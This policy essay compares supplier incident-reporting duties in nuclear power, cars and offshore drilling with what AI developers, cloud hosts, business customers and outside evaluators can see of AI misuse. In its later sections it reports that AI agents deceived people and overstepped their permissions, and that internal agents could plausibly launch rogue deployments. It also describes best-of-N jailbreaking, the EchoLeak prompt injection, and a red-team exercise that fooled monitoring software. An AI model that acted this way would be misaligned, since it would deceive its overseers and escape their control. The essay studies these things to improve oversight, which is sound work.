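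By February 1978 the rule was fully in force, and Babcock & Wilcox had an accompanying procedure that required any employee who spotted a possible safety problem to fill in a form, which went to Taylor's section for evaluation. Dunn had written a memo instead. Taylor told counsel for the President's Commission that the same words on the form would "certainly" have gone into the procedure, and he guessed that final action would then have taken less than three months. He accepted that he could have put the memo into the procedure himself, but said he had never thought of doing so.

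Company records show that somebody at Babcock & Wilcox did file a form about a related problem, a gap in the analysis of small leaks, on 7 April 1978, two months after Dunn's memo. Taylor's section reported it to the NRC five days later. By 25 April, a press release had announced new operating procedures and limits at seven reactors, including both units at Three Mile Island. The same office could evidently get a warning to operators in under three weeks.

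Taylor did not see the problem as the kind that Part 21 was about, so the form can't be the whole explanation. The rule's definition of a defect deals mostly with parts that differ from what the buyer ordered. Taylor thought Dunn's warning implied nothing wrong with the plant's design and called only for clearer instructions. Forms about operators' actions were very rare. The commission's chairman, John Kemeny, suggested that the regulation drew the company's attention towards design and away from operators, and Taylor called that a fair assessment.

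The NRC was stricter. Its *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980) cited the missing instructions as a defect that the company should have evaluated under its own procedure. In September 1979, six months after the accident, an NRC inspector found that the staff responsible still did not consider the issue significant enough for that procedure.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, which was buying Babcock & Wilcox reactors, also tried to warn the company. In April 1978 it sent Babcock & Wilcox a report by C. Michelson on how a reactor would shed heat during a very small leak. The company replied in January 1979 that it had already evaluated these concerns. The NRC cited the company for not putting this report through the Part 21 procedure either.

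For these failures and two others, the NRC counted 115 days of violation, from 4 December 1978 to the day of the accident. At $5,000 a day the penalty came to $575,000, but the law capped it at $100,000. Babcock & Wilcox had paid by July 1980, when the NRC's enforcement director told the company that its procedures still needed improvement (Stello, 1980). Among other things, the NRC wanted time limits for evaluating a concern and an end to delays over who would fund the work.

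### Reasons to keep the customer in the dark

The other two failures are more troubling, because in both, employees proposed in writing to withhold information. In November 1978 Toledo Edison asked whether it could lower the water level set for the steam generators at Davis-Besse from ten feet to three. While checking, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox found that the formal safety analysis had assumed 32 feet, and that no formal analysis existed for ten. Colleagues noticed another gap in the analysis, for small leaks with the main coolant pumps running. Several of them urged the company to do the missing analyses, but suggested not telling the NRC or Toledo Edison in the meantime.

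NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* (1980) records what they said when investigators came to interview them. All maintained that they had seen no safety hazard. They had feared that the NRC would overreact to a technicality, perhaps by demanding an analysis at impossible speed and shutting plants when it didn't arrive. Lucius Cartin, who wrote one of the memos, explained why the customer had to be kept out of it as well. Plant owners were under stricter reporting requirements than suppliers, so telling Toledo Edison would amount to telling the NRC. A strict duty on the customer had given the supplier a reason not to talk to it. (Two employees believed that Toledo Edison already knew the analyses were missing.)

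The engineers' agreement about the hazard was weaker evidence than it looked, because several of them had relied on the judgment of Bert Dunn, whose own warning that February had led to no action. They may still have been right. Robert Jones, a supervisor, said he wanted some documentation of a hazard before he would file a safety form, although the missing analysis would have supplied that documentation. Jones wrote a memo asking for the analysis, but a licensing engineer who received the memo took no action, reasoning that anything important would have come on a form.

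Before the accident, employees filed about 20 forms a year, and about one in five led to a report. So Part 21 did bring the NRC information it might not otherwise have had. It worked when an engineer had already decided that something was a safety problem and had written it up in the right format.

### Suppliers who refused the duty

Nuclear firms began writing Part 21 into orders for handrails, drainpipes and identification tags, which have no bearing on reactor safety. Some companies further down the supply chain tried to avoid the rule, and some divisions of General Electric refused to supply components if the order invoked it. In October 1978 the NRC exempted suppliers of "commercial grade" items (roughly, off-the-shelf goods) and put the duty on whoever later designates the item for safety use.

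NRC staff argued that the rule was making needed parts hard to obtain and could harm safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists and Natural Resources Defense Council's *Comments on Amendments to 10 CFR Part 21 and Request for Amendment*, filed less than a month before Three Mile Island, called this unsupported. The two groups had read the staff's internal documents and thought that a main objection was the risk of financial liability. They also pointed out that when a bolt's strength depends on its steel, only the maker's records show which batch of steel went into it, and a buyer without those records would have to test every bolt. The exemption therefore moved the duty to the buyer, who was less able to find the defect.

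In its standard purchase order, Babcock & Wilcox told suppliers to notify it of any problem and said that it would notify the NRC "as required". The inspector objected that this tended to stop suppliers from judging defects for themselves and reporting them directly, as Part 21 required. A notification clause in a contract can therefore weaken a legal duty to report if suppliers take it to mean that the customer will do the reporting.

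Some of these gaps have closed. NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-76* (1991) announced time limits for evaluating possible defects and for passing information from vendors to buyers. The current text of eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977) gives a company 60 days to evaluate a problem or send the NRC an interim report. A supplier that cannot do the evaluation must tell its customers within five working days. Suppliers must also keep a list of the buyers of each safety-related part for ten years, so that they know whom to warn.

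Commercial-grade suppliers are still exempt, and suppliers' directors are still treated more mildly, facing a civil penalty only for knowing failures. The 60 days start at "discovery", which the rule defines as the completion of the first document that identifies the problem within the company's evaluation procedure. Dunn's memo never entered that procedure, so the 60 days might not have started even under today's rule.

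### Cars: Firestone, Ford and the TREAD Act

In the 1990s the tread began peeling off some Firestone tyres at high speed, often on Ford Explorers, which then tended to roll over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) linked 271 deaths in the United States to the failures. American law already required car and tyre makers to report a safety defect, but only after they had decided that one existed.

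Ford and Firestone each held part of the evidence. Tyre makers handle their own warranties, so Firestone had the claims for failed tyres and the damage they caused. Ford had reports of crashes abroad, and from August 1999 it replaced Firestone tyres in Saudi Arabia and neighbouring countries. It did not tell NHTSA about the replacements, and the law did not require it to. When Ford's analysts obtained Firestone's claims data in the summer of 2000, they found that the failures were concentrated in particular tyres, including many from one factory in Decatur, Illinois. Firestone announced a recall of 14.4 million tyres that August. This case is closer to split knowledge than the Babcock & Wilcox case, although Firestone's claims data was the strongest single piece of evidence and Firestone could have analysed it without Ford.

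NHTSA also received a warning in July 1998, when Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, told it about 21 cases of tread failure in Firestone tyres. The agency did not open an investigation until May 2000.

Congress responded within months of the recall with the TREAD Act, which removes most of the need for companies to judge whether a hazard exists before reporting. Larger vehicle makers must send NHTSA quarterly figures on warranty claims, complaints, property damage and reports from the field, along with claims and notices of deaths and injuries, even if they don't suspect a problem. Tyre makers must do the same with a similar but shorter set. Most makers of other parts report only claims and notices about deaths. Companies must also report safety recalls abroad within five working days, even if they have announced none in the United States.

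The early-warning data did not prevent another scandal, over General Motors ignition switches that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. In 2007 a NHTSA official proposed investigating why airbags in some of these cars had failed to deploy, but the agency decided against it. General Motors recalled the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2015 that NHTSA did not follow standard statistical practice when it analysed the data, and did too little to check that manufacturers' submissions were complete. Honda had left out 1,729 claims and notices of deaths and injuries over eleven years, and agreed to pay $70 million for this and other reporting failures.

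The regulator therefore had a lot of information but no reliable way to find a signal in it or notice what was missing. NHTSA has still used the reports to support investigations, and a company that must count its own claims every quarter has less excuse for not looking at them. But this kind of statistical reporting is a poor guide to rare accidents, because it needs many similar events before a pattern stands out.

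### Offshore drilling after Macondo

The offshore reforms left the legal duty mostly with the operator. In October 2010 the Interior Department gave every operator in federal waters until November 2011 to have a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS), a written programme for analysing hazards, controlling changes to a plan, investigating incidents and choosing contractors. Contractors did not need their own SEMS, but the operator had to check their safety record and agree with them in advance whose safety practices would apply. Companies usually record this agreement in a "bridging document", where they compare the operator's procedures with the contractor's and specify which to follow for a given task.

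A good bridging document could have specified who had to call staff onshore about an unusual pressure test result, but it probably would not have covered Transocean's near miss in the North Sea.

The regulator also tried to hold contractors directly responsible. In October 2011 the new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement cited Transocean and Halliburton, along with BP, for violations at Macondo. The government had never issued such citations to a contractor that was not the well's operator. It later cited other contractors as well.

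The courts then undercut the policy. In *Island Operating v. Jewell* (2016), a federal court in Louisiana held that the bureau had no authority to cite a contractor under its offshore rules. In *United States v. Moss* (2017), prosecutors had charged contractors with crimes under the same rules after an explosion killed three workers in November 2012 on a platform operated by Black Elk Energy. The federal appeals court for the region upheld the dismissal of those charges because the rules placed their duties on leaseholders and operators, and the government had applied them that way for decades. Other laws still applied to contractors, who also faced water pollution charges in the same case. But a regulator that wants to punish a supplier for not reporting a hazard evidently needs a rule that names suppliers, as Part 21 does.

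For near misses, the bureau chose confidentiality instead of penalties. SafeOCS, which opened in 2015, takes reports from companies and individual workers. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics runs it, and a federal confidentiality law bars that agency from passing identifiable reports to the offshore regulator. The hope is that contractors will report close calls if doing so cannot bring a citation or embarrass a customer. Near-miss reporting is voluntary, so the system includes only the near misses that companies and workers choose to report. Since 2016, operators have also had to report certain failures of well-control equipment, and those reports go into SafeOCS.

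Probably none of these laws would have got Halliburton's foam test results to the crew of the Deepwater Horizon. A duty like Part 21's depends on somebody at the supplier recognising a hazard, and Halliburton's lead engineer had not foreseen a well-control problem. Automatic reporting like the TREAD Act's would have sent the raw results to the regulator whatever he thought of them. But like the well's live pressure readings, the results would have helped only if somebody was checking them for danger.

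## What cloud hosts and business customers can see

A law that makes companies hand over evidence of incidents works only if someone has kept the evidence. Which company holds the record of a dangerous request to an AI model depends on how the user reached the model, and sometimes on one setting in a customer's account.

### Three routes to a model

Suppose a user asks a model to write a program that steals passwords from a hospital's staff. The model writes it, and a week later the hospital finds that an intruder has accessed its patient records. An investigator would want the request (the "prompt"), the model's reply (the "output"), the user's identity, a record of the network traffic and an account of what happened at the hospital.

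The simplest route to a model is the developer's own service. If someone used the developer's chat app, the developer has the text, the account details and the internet address they connected from. If they used another company's app, which sends prompts through the developer's API, the developer still receives the text. But it arrives under the app company's account and from its servers, so only the app company knows which of its users typed it.

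Cloud companies also sell access to models through their own marketplaces, such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry (part of Azure) and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). A business can use a model through its existing cloud account. The cloud company carries the traffic and knows who pays, but the text sent to and from the model may stay with the cloud company, go to the developer or not be kept.

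Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines or rented ones, and the developer sees none of it. A cloud host that rents out the machines knows who its customers are and can measure their traffic, but doesn't normally look at what they run.

| How the person reached the model | Who may hold the prompt and output | Who can identify the person | Who can see network traffic |
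| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's chat app | Developer | Developer | Developer and its cloud host |
| App using the developer's API | App company and developer | App company | App company; developer sees only the app's servers |
| App using a cloud marketplace | App company, plus the cloud company or the developer | App company | App company; cloud company sees only the app's servers |
| Downloaded weights on rented machines | The person | Cloud host | Cloud host |
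| Downloaded weights at home | The person | Nobody, from the model's use alone | The person's internet provider |

In every case the hospital sees the damage, and it may have no idea that a model was involved.

### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep

All three marketplaces sell Anthropic's Claude models, but they handle the records differently. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default required prompts and outputs from its strongest models to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through.

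Anthropic was at first due to receive the text stored on Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to agree to this, with human review, although data from all earlier models had stayed inside AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS has since changed the terms. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps text from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days and its own staff may review it, but Anthropic does not receive it. AWS reviews the text because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access, but AWS's documentation doesn't explain whether the reviewers tell Anthropic what they find, even in general terms. With an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, Bedrock keeps nothing, whatever the customer's settings.

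It is less clear who gets the data on Google's platform. Google Cloud stores all prompts and outputs for Claude Fable and several OpenAI models for up to 30 days, and tells customers that they must share the Fable 5 data with Anthropic. Anthropic tells customers that the data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's software examines the logs inside Google's cloud, and Google does say that both companies run automated checks on them. For most of its own Gemini models, Google stores only prompts that its software flags as suspicious, for up to 90 days. By default, it exempts customers that have signed a Master Agreement with Google Cloud.

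Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Azure and promises customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts or outputs. Microsoft's software looks for signs of repeated abuse and may pick a sample of a customer's text for review, first by an AI model and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. According to an answer on the company's support forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025), Microsoft stores the text for up to 30 days.

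When a customer uses Claude on Azure, Anthropic operates the model and processes the data, while Microsoft provides the login, billing and access controls. Anthropic's automatic safeguards can also flag text for its own reviewers, which sends the text outside Azure, as InfoQ (2026) noted from Microsoft's documentation. A company that uses GPT and Claude through a single Azure account could therefore have its flagged GPT transcripts at Microsoft and its flagged Claude transcripts at Anthropic. A law that required only "the cloud host" to report dangerous requests would miss those in the Claude transcripts.

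### Zero data retention

Some customers arrange to be the only ones who keep their prompts and outputs. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not keep an eligible customer's prompts or outputs after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI must report by law. Microsoft offers a similar arrangement, "modified abuse monitoring", but warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review. On Google's platform, a customer has to change several settings to prevent retention. Even then, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, queries are stored for up to three days when a model uses the standard Google Search feature.

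If the hospital's attacker reached the model through a company with zero data retention, the developer would keep no copy of the conversation after the model answered. The developer's software would still check each request as it came in, but separately from the others.

Customers have good reasons to limit who can read their data. Law firms hold privileged documents and drug companies hold safety reports, and strict rules govern who may read them. A business that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its own customers and rewrite contracts. Commercial rivalry probably matters too, since Google and Amazon sell models that compete with Claude, and few companies want a competitor's staff reading their customers' work. Microsoft objected to Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule when Fable 5 came out, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data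 Retention Policy*.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* presents the opposing case. Some of the misuse Anthropic had seen involved logins stolen from business customers, which are hard to spot without watching for abnormal behaviour over time. Sophisticated attackers also spread their work over many sessions and accounts. In both cases the customer is also a victim and might not, on its own, notice the misuse.

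Both developers have tried to avoid the conflict by leaving the logs with the customer. OpenAI was testing its system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026 and planned to start rolling it out in September. Its software examines related conversations together, sends the customer a full alert, and sends OpenAI only the category and severity. Anthropic planned to introduce its version in phases from autumn 2026. It would let customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts and would send alerts to their staff. Until it is ready, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

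These systems protect privacy and should catch patterns that checks on single requests miss. They would also, by design, split knowledge of an attack between the developer and its customers. Suppose a hundred businesses each get an alert about the same new trick. OpenAI's system would let it count a hundred alerts in one category but not read them to see whether the trick was the same. Each business could read its own alert but wouldn't know about the other 99. Customers may choose to show OpenAI the text, which would solve the problem if enough of them did. Neither developer said in its announcement whether its software can compare activity across customers.

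### What a host can tell without reading anything

A cloud host that only rents out machines can see less. Encryption hides data in storage and on the network, and newer chips can also keep data encrypted in memory during processing, so the host's engineers cannot read it there. Where the host could still read the data, its contract usually forbids it. But the host has to bill its customers, so it knows how many chips each one used and for how long. It can also measure how much power its machines draw, how much network traffic they send, and where that traffic goes.

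From this it can often tell what sort of work a large customer is doing. Chips that are training a model run at a steady load for weeks and exchange huge amounts of data with each other, but little with the outside world. When a model is answering the public, the load rises and falls with its users' day. The host can also estimate the total amount of computing:

$$C = N \times R \times u \times t$$

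Here $N$ is the number of chips, $R$ is the number of operations each can do per second, $u$ is the fraction of that speed the customer achieves, and $t$ is the time in seconds. Take 30,000 chips that can each do $10^{15}$ operations per second, running for 100 days at 40% of full speed:

$$30{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^6 \approx 1.0 \times 10^{26}$$

The host knows everything except $u$. If $u$ is between 20% and 60%, the total lies between about 0.5 and 1.6 times $10^{26}$. That estimate is good enough to recognise one of the largest training runs, but too rough to tell whether a customer has crossed an exact legal threshold. If the customer divides the work between two hosts, each sees only half of it.

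None of this helps much in the hospital case. Writing a short malicious program takes a few seconds of computing, which wouldn't stand out on a bill. A host might notice a rented machine trying to log in to thousands of others, or receive a complaint from a victim, but it couldn't tell from the traffic alone whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI model was behind it.

### The 2024 plan to make cloud companies report

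The US government once proposed to use what cloud hosts know about their customers. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The order set an interim threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, about the size of the run above. The department published its proposal in January 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

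Lennart Heim and colleagues made the best-known case for this approach the same year, in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They argued that cloud companies could act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments by keeping records, securing models, checking customers' claims and sometimes enforcing the rules. Few companies can supply enough hardware to train the largest models, and those companies already collect much of the relevant information to run their business.

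The proposal would have required hosts to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and to verify the identity of foreign customers. Hosts would also have had to make foreign resellers do the same, and to report to the department when they knew that a deal could allow a foreign customer to train such a model.

The definition of knowledge included awareness of a high probability, and the department could infer that awareness from a company's "willful avoidance of facts". A host therefore could not have escaped the duty by choosing not to look. This is stricter than the nuclear rule, under which the 60-day period might never start for a memo like Dunn's.

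When the department first consulted on identity checks, in 2021, most respondents expected the checks to be a burden. Some predicted that skilled attackers would evade them, and others predicted that foreign customers would move to cloud companies abroad. The 2024 proposal left out the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies and did not require hosts to verify American customers.

The reporting requirement would have been a weak way to learn about incidents in any case. Hosts would have told the government that a customer might be training a powerful model, not that anything had gone wrong. The department asked whether hosts should also report "red flags", meaning signs of possible malicious activity, which would have been closer to a duty to report incident signals.

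The department never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Congress has since turned to export controls. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled chips, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Another law firm, Freshfields, noted in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) that the bill was still in Congress at the end of July. The bill could stop some foreign customers from renting advanced chips, but its aim is not to find out about accidents.

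### Why the business customer sees the harm first

In the chatbot example, the clinics, as the API customer, knew the patient's weight and what the doctor had prescribed. The developer didn't, so it might have had the transcript with the tenfold dose for a month without knowing anything was wrong.

But the clinics can't easily tell whether the model was at fault. Their own software might have dropped a decimal point from the patient's record, fetched an outdated dosing sheet, or cut off the end of a long set of instructions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give a similar example, in which a shop's AI assistant usually bases its advice on a customer's past orders. Sometimes the order database limits how often the assistant can query it, and the assistant falls back on generic advice. It then looks to the shopper, and perhaps to the shop, as if the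 model has got worse.

Asking the model the same question again may not settle it either. A model's replies are partly random, so a rare error often doesn't reappear. If the model makes the dosing mistake once in every 1,000 replies, the clinics would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it again in 100 tries, and would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance.

The developer is in a better position than any single customer to find a pattern. Suppose 500 clinic chains each get 2,000 replies about doses a month. At that error rate, each chain would have about two mistakes a month, which it could put down to bad luck, while the developer's servers would have handled about a thousand. But nothing in the text marks those replies as wrong. This fits the definition of split knowledge quite well, because the developer handles enough replies to show a pattern while its customers know the outcomes.

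Developers don't always understand the effects of their own changes. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company then suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have caused the problem in combination. A business whose chatbot suddenly started agreeing with everybody could not have worked that out, because it didn't know what had changed.

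NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that developers tell the businesses that use their models what the models are for, and that those businesses report back on the models' actual effects. This would help with the dosing error only if someone at the clinics thought two odd replies were worth reporting.

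### What an investigator needs, and who has it

Ezell and colleagues worked out what an investigator would need to know to explain an accident involving an AI agent, a model that takes actions for its user, such as sending emails or running programs. They look for causes in how the developer built the system, the situation the agent was working in, and the errors the agent made. An agent might overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good plan wrongly.

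They ask for logs of the agent's activity, documents about the system, and details of the tools it used. When a business has built the agent on a developer's API, these items divide roughly as follows.

| What the investigator needs | Who is likely to have it |
| --- | --- |
| The standing instructions for the model | The business, which usually writes them |
| The user's prompts and the agent's replies | The business; also the developer or cloud company, for as long as it keeps them |
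| Web pages, emails and files the agent read | The business and the user |
| Logs of the software that connects the model to its tools | The business |
| The model's written reasoning | The developer or cloud company, if it keeps it; the business may get only a summary |
| Times, sessions and account identities | The business for its users; the developer or cloud company for the business's account |
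| Training methods, training data and recent changes to the model | The developer |
| The exact model version and its settings | The developer and the business |
| Access to the same model, to re-run the event | The developer; also a cloud company that runs the model |
| Each tool's version, permissions, errors and state at the time | The business, the user and the tool's maker |

Even one flaw can involve several rows of the table. In 2025 researchers found that they could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, reveal confidential data by sending its user an email with hidden instructions, even if the user didn't click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as somebody else's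 and obeyed anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, Copilot's logs, the model's reasoning and details of how Copilot's defences worked before and after the fix. A customer who was attacked could provide the email, but Microsoft would have to provide most of the rest.

The model's written reasoning is probably the most useful item, though it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer, and it is one of the items a business is least likely to have in full. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the businesses that deploy agents store complete logs for an initial period, and keep them longer if an investigation needs them or if the work is risky, such as helping with financial decisions. They accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible when a customer has zero data retention, and suggest granting zero retention only to customers who meet strict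 criteria. Those criteria should reduce deliberate misuse, but a trustworthy customer, such as a hospital, can still have an accident.

### Microsoft's test in India

Sometimes the business customer knows more than the developer because it runs its own trial. In June 2024 The New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. The two companies had a joint board to review the safety of such releases. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval, and that the board found out after reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users.

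Microsoft at first denied that the tests in India had used any OpenAI model. It later told the newspaper that it had run small trials mixing in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand but approved them afterwards. Microsoft has therefore confirmed the central claim, but OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed publicly that the approval was missing. The account of how the board found out comes from Kokotajlo, who heard it from others.

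If that account is right, members of the public gave the warning about Bing's behaviour, and the people responsible for judging the model's safety learned of the trial only because something had gone wrong with it. Microsoft knew all along what it was testing and where, and could simply have told the board.

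## What external evaluators, data vendors and investors can see

External evaluators usually sign an agreement with the developer before seeing anything, so they are less free to discuss problems they find in a model than Microsoft was to discuss its trial in India. Data vendors and investors also promise confidentiality, though they see quite different things.

### What evaluators agree to

A developer that lets outsiders examine an unreleased model wants to protect its technical secrets and read the evaluator's report before the public does. The evaluator wants enough access to reach a sound conclusion and the right to publish it. Their agreement may allow the developer to redact the report or veto its publication.

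METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has published a good deal about the terms on which it works with developers, and its terms with Anthropic have changed quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

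The newer terms are more generous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. If Anthropic redacts something, METR may disclose that it did and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

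Some redactions are minor. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it removed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato, a METR employee, listed these cuts in an online discussion and said none had affected the conclusions.

METR also has strict confidentiality rules of its own. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers testing a model see its outputs (METR, 2026). Staff may not comment on a developer using non-public information, and according to the policy, even denying that METR has access to a model can reveal something. Rival developers probably wouldn't share an evaluator without rules like these. But the rules could split knowledge inside the evaluator. If one team saw a mild fault in one company's model and another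 team saw the same fault in a competitor's, each might think it was a quirk, and neither could check the other's transcripts.

An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for publicly available models. In May, someone probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information. It called both events near misses and published an account of them at the end of August.

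### One evaluator at four developers

For its Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. Companies also reported some incidents to METR privately.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results. AI agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but they could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it.

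A developer that sees only its own agents cheating might blame a recent change to its training. Similar evidence from several companies makes that explanation less convincing. Developers can't see their rivals' private data, so none of them could have made this comparison alone. This is one of the few cases in which someone pooled what competitors knew.

METR could still pool only what the companies had noticed and chosen to share, unless it looked for itself, as it did at Anthropic. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside the company, playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. In October 2026 METR announced in its *Updates* that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out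 with the non-profit Redwood Research, had also found new weaknesses. METR therefore knows how to get past some of the monitoring at two competing companies. Each might benefit from hearing about the other's weaknesses, but METR can pass on only what its agreements allow.

Preparing for an outside review can also make a company look harder at its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling material for METR, the company came across a set of transcripts that its first search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident.

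### Conclusions without the evidence

Some of the most important evidence in METR's reviews of Anthropic that autumn could not be published. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that act on goals their developers did not intend. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

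In November the question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company had told the public in August that its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold by July.

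METR published a broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and a table of the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

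Publishing the table is much better than publishing nothing, because a regulator who reads it knows what to ask for. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, and METR accepts that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. They also can't tell whether two worried evaluators have separate evidence or have both read the same withheld log.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Unlike financial auditors, who can apply known standards to secret accounts, evaluators of AI risk are still working out what the standards should be, which is hard to do if other researchers can't see the evidence.

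Anthropic has published a complaint about its own redactions. It gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and had it check the draft risk report against them. The resulting review criticised the company for fully redacting an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have published a version without the sensitive details. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report anyway.

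### Whether evaluators can afford to speak

An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get access to the next model. The developer can choose a gentler evaluator, and one without access has much less to publish. A researcher who hopes to be invited back might therefore soften a sentence without being threatened or asked.

METR's main protection is its funding. According to its website, it takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, though it does use significant free access to their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It could therefore survive a dispute with one developer, although it would lose access to that developer's models.

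METR has also published some harsh verdicts. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and poorly framed questions. That report relied heavily on internal tests and surveys, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The terms of their review would have allowed Anthropic to suppress all of it. By then Anthropic had given METR more access.

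A veto makes such a record hard to interpret, though. If a developer blocked one review in ten, the public would see only the other nine, and each might truthfully state that the developer had made no redactions. Nothing suggests that Anthropic blocked any reviews, but under the old terms readers had to trust that it hadn't. After an earlier review, in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the process. That review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), drew on drafts with and without redactions, so METR could at least compare the two.

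Commercial testers such as Irregular depend on developers for income as well as access. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute do not need developers' fees, and the Institute reported an incident in its own testing.

### Data vendors and their workers

Data vendors know who is producing and grading the training data and how carefully anyone checked those people, which evaluators usually don't know. Anthropic needed this information in 2025 and 2026.

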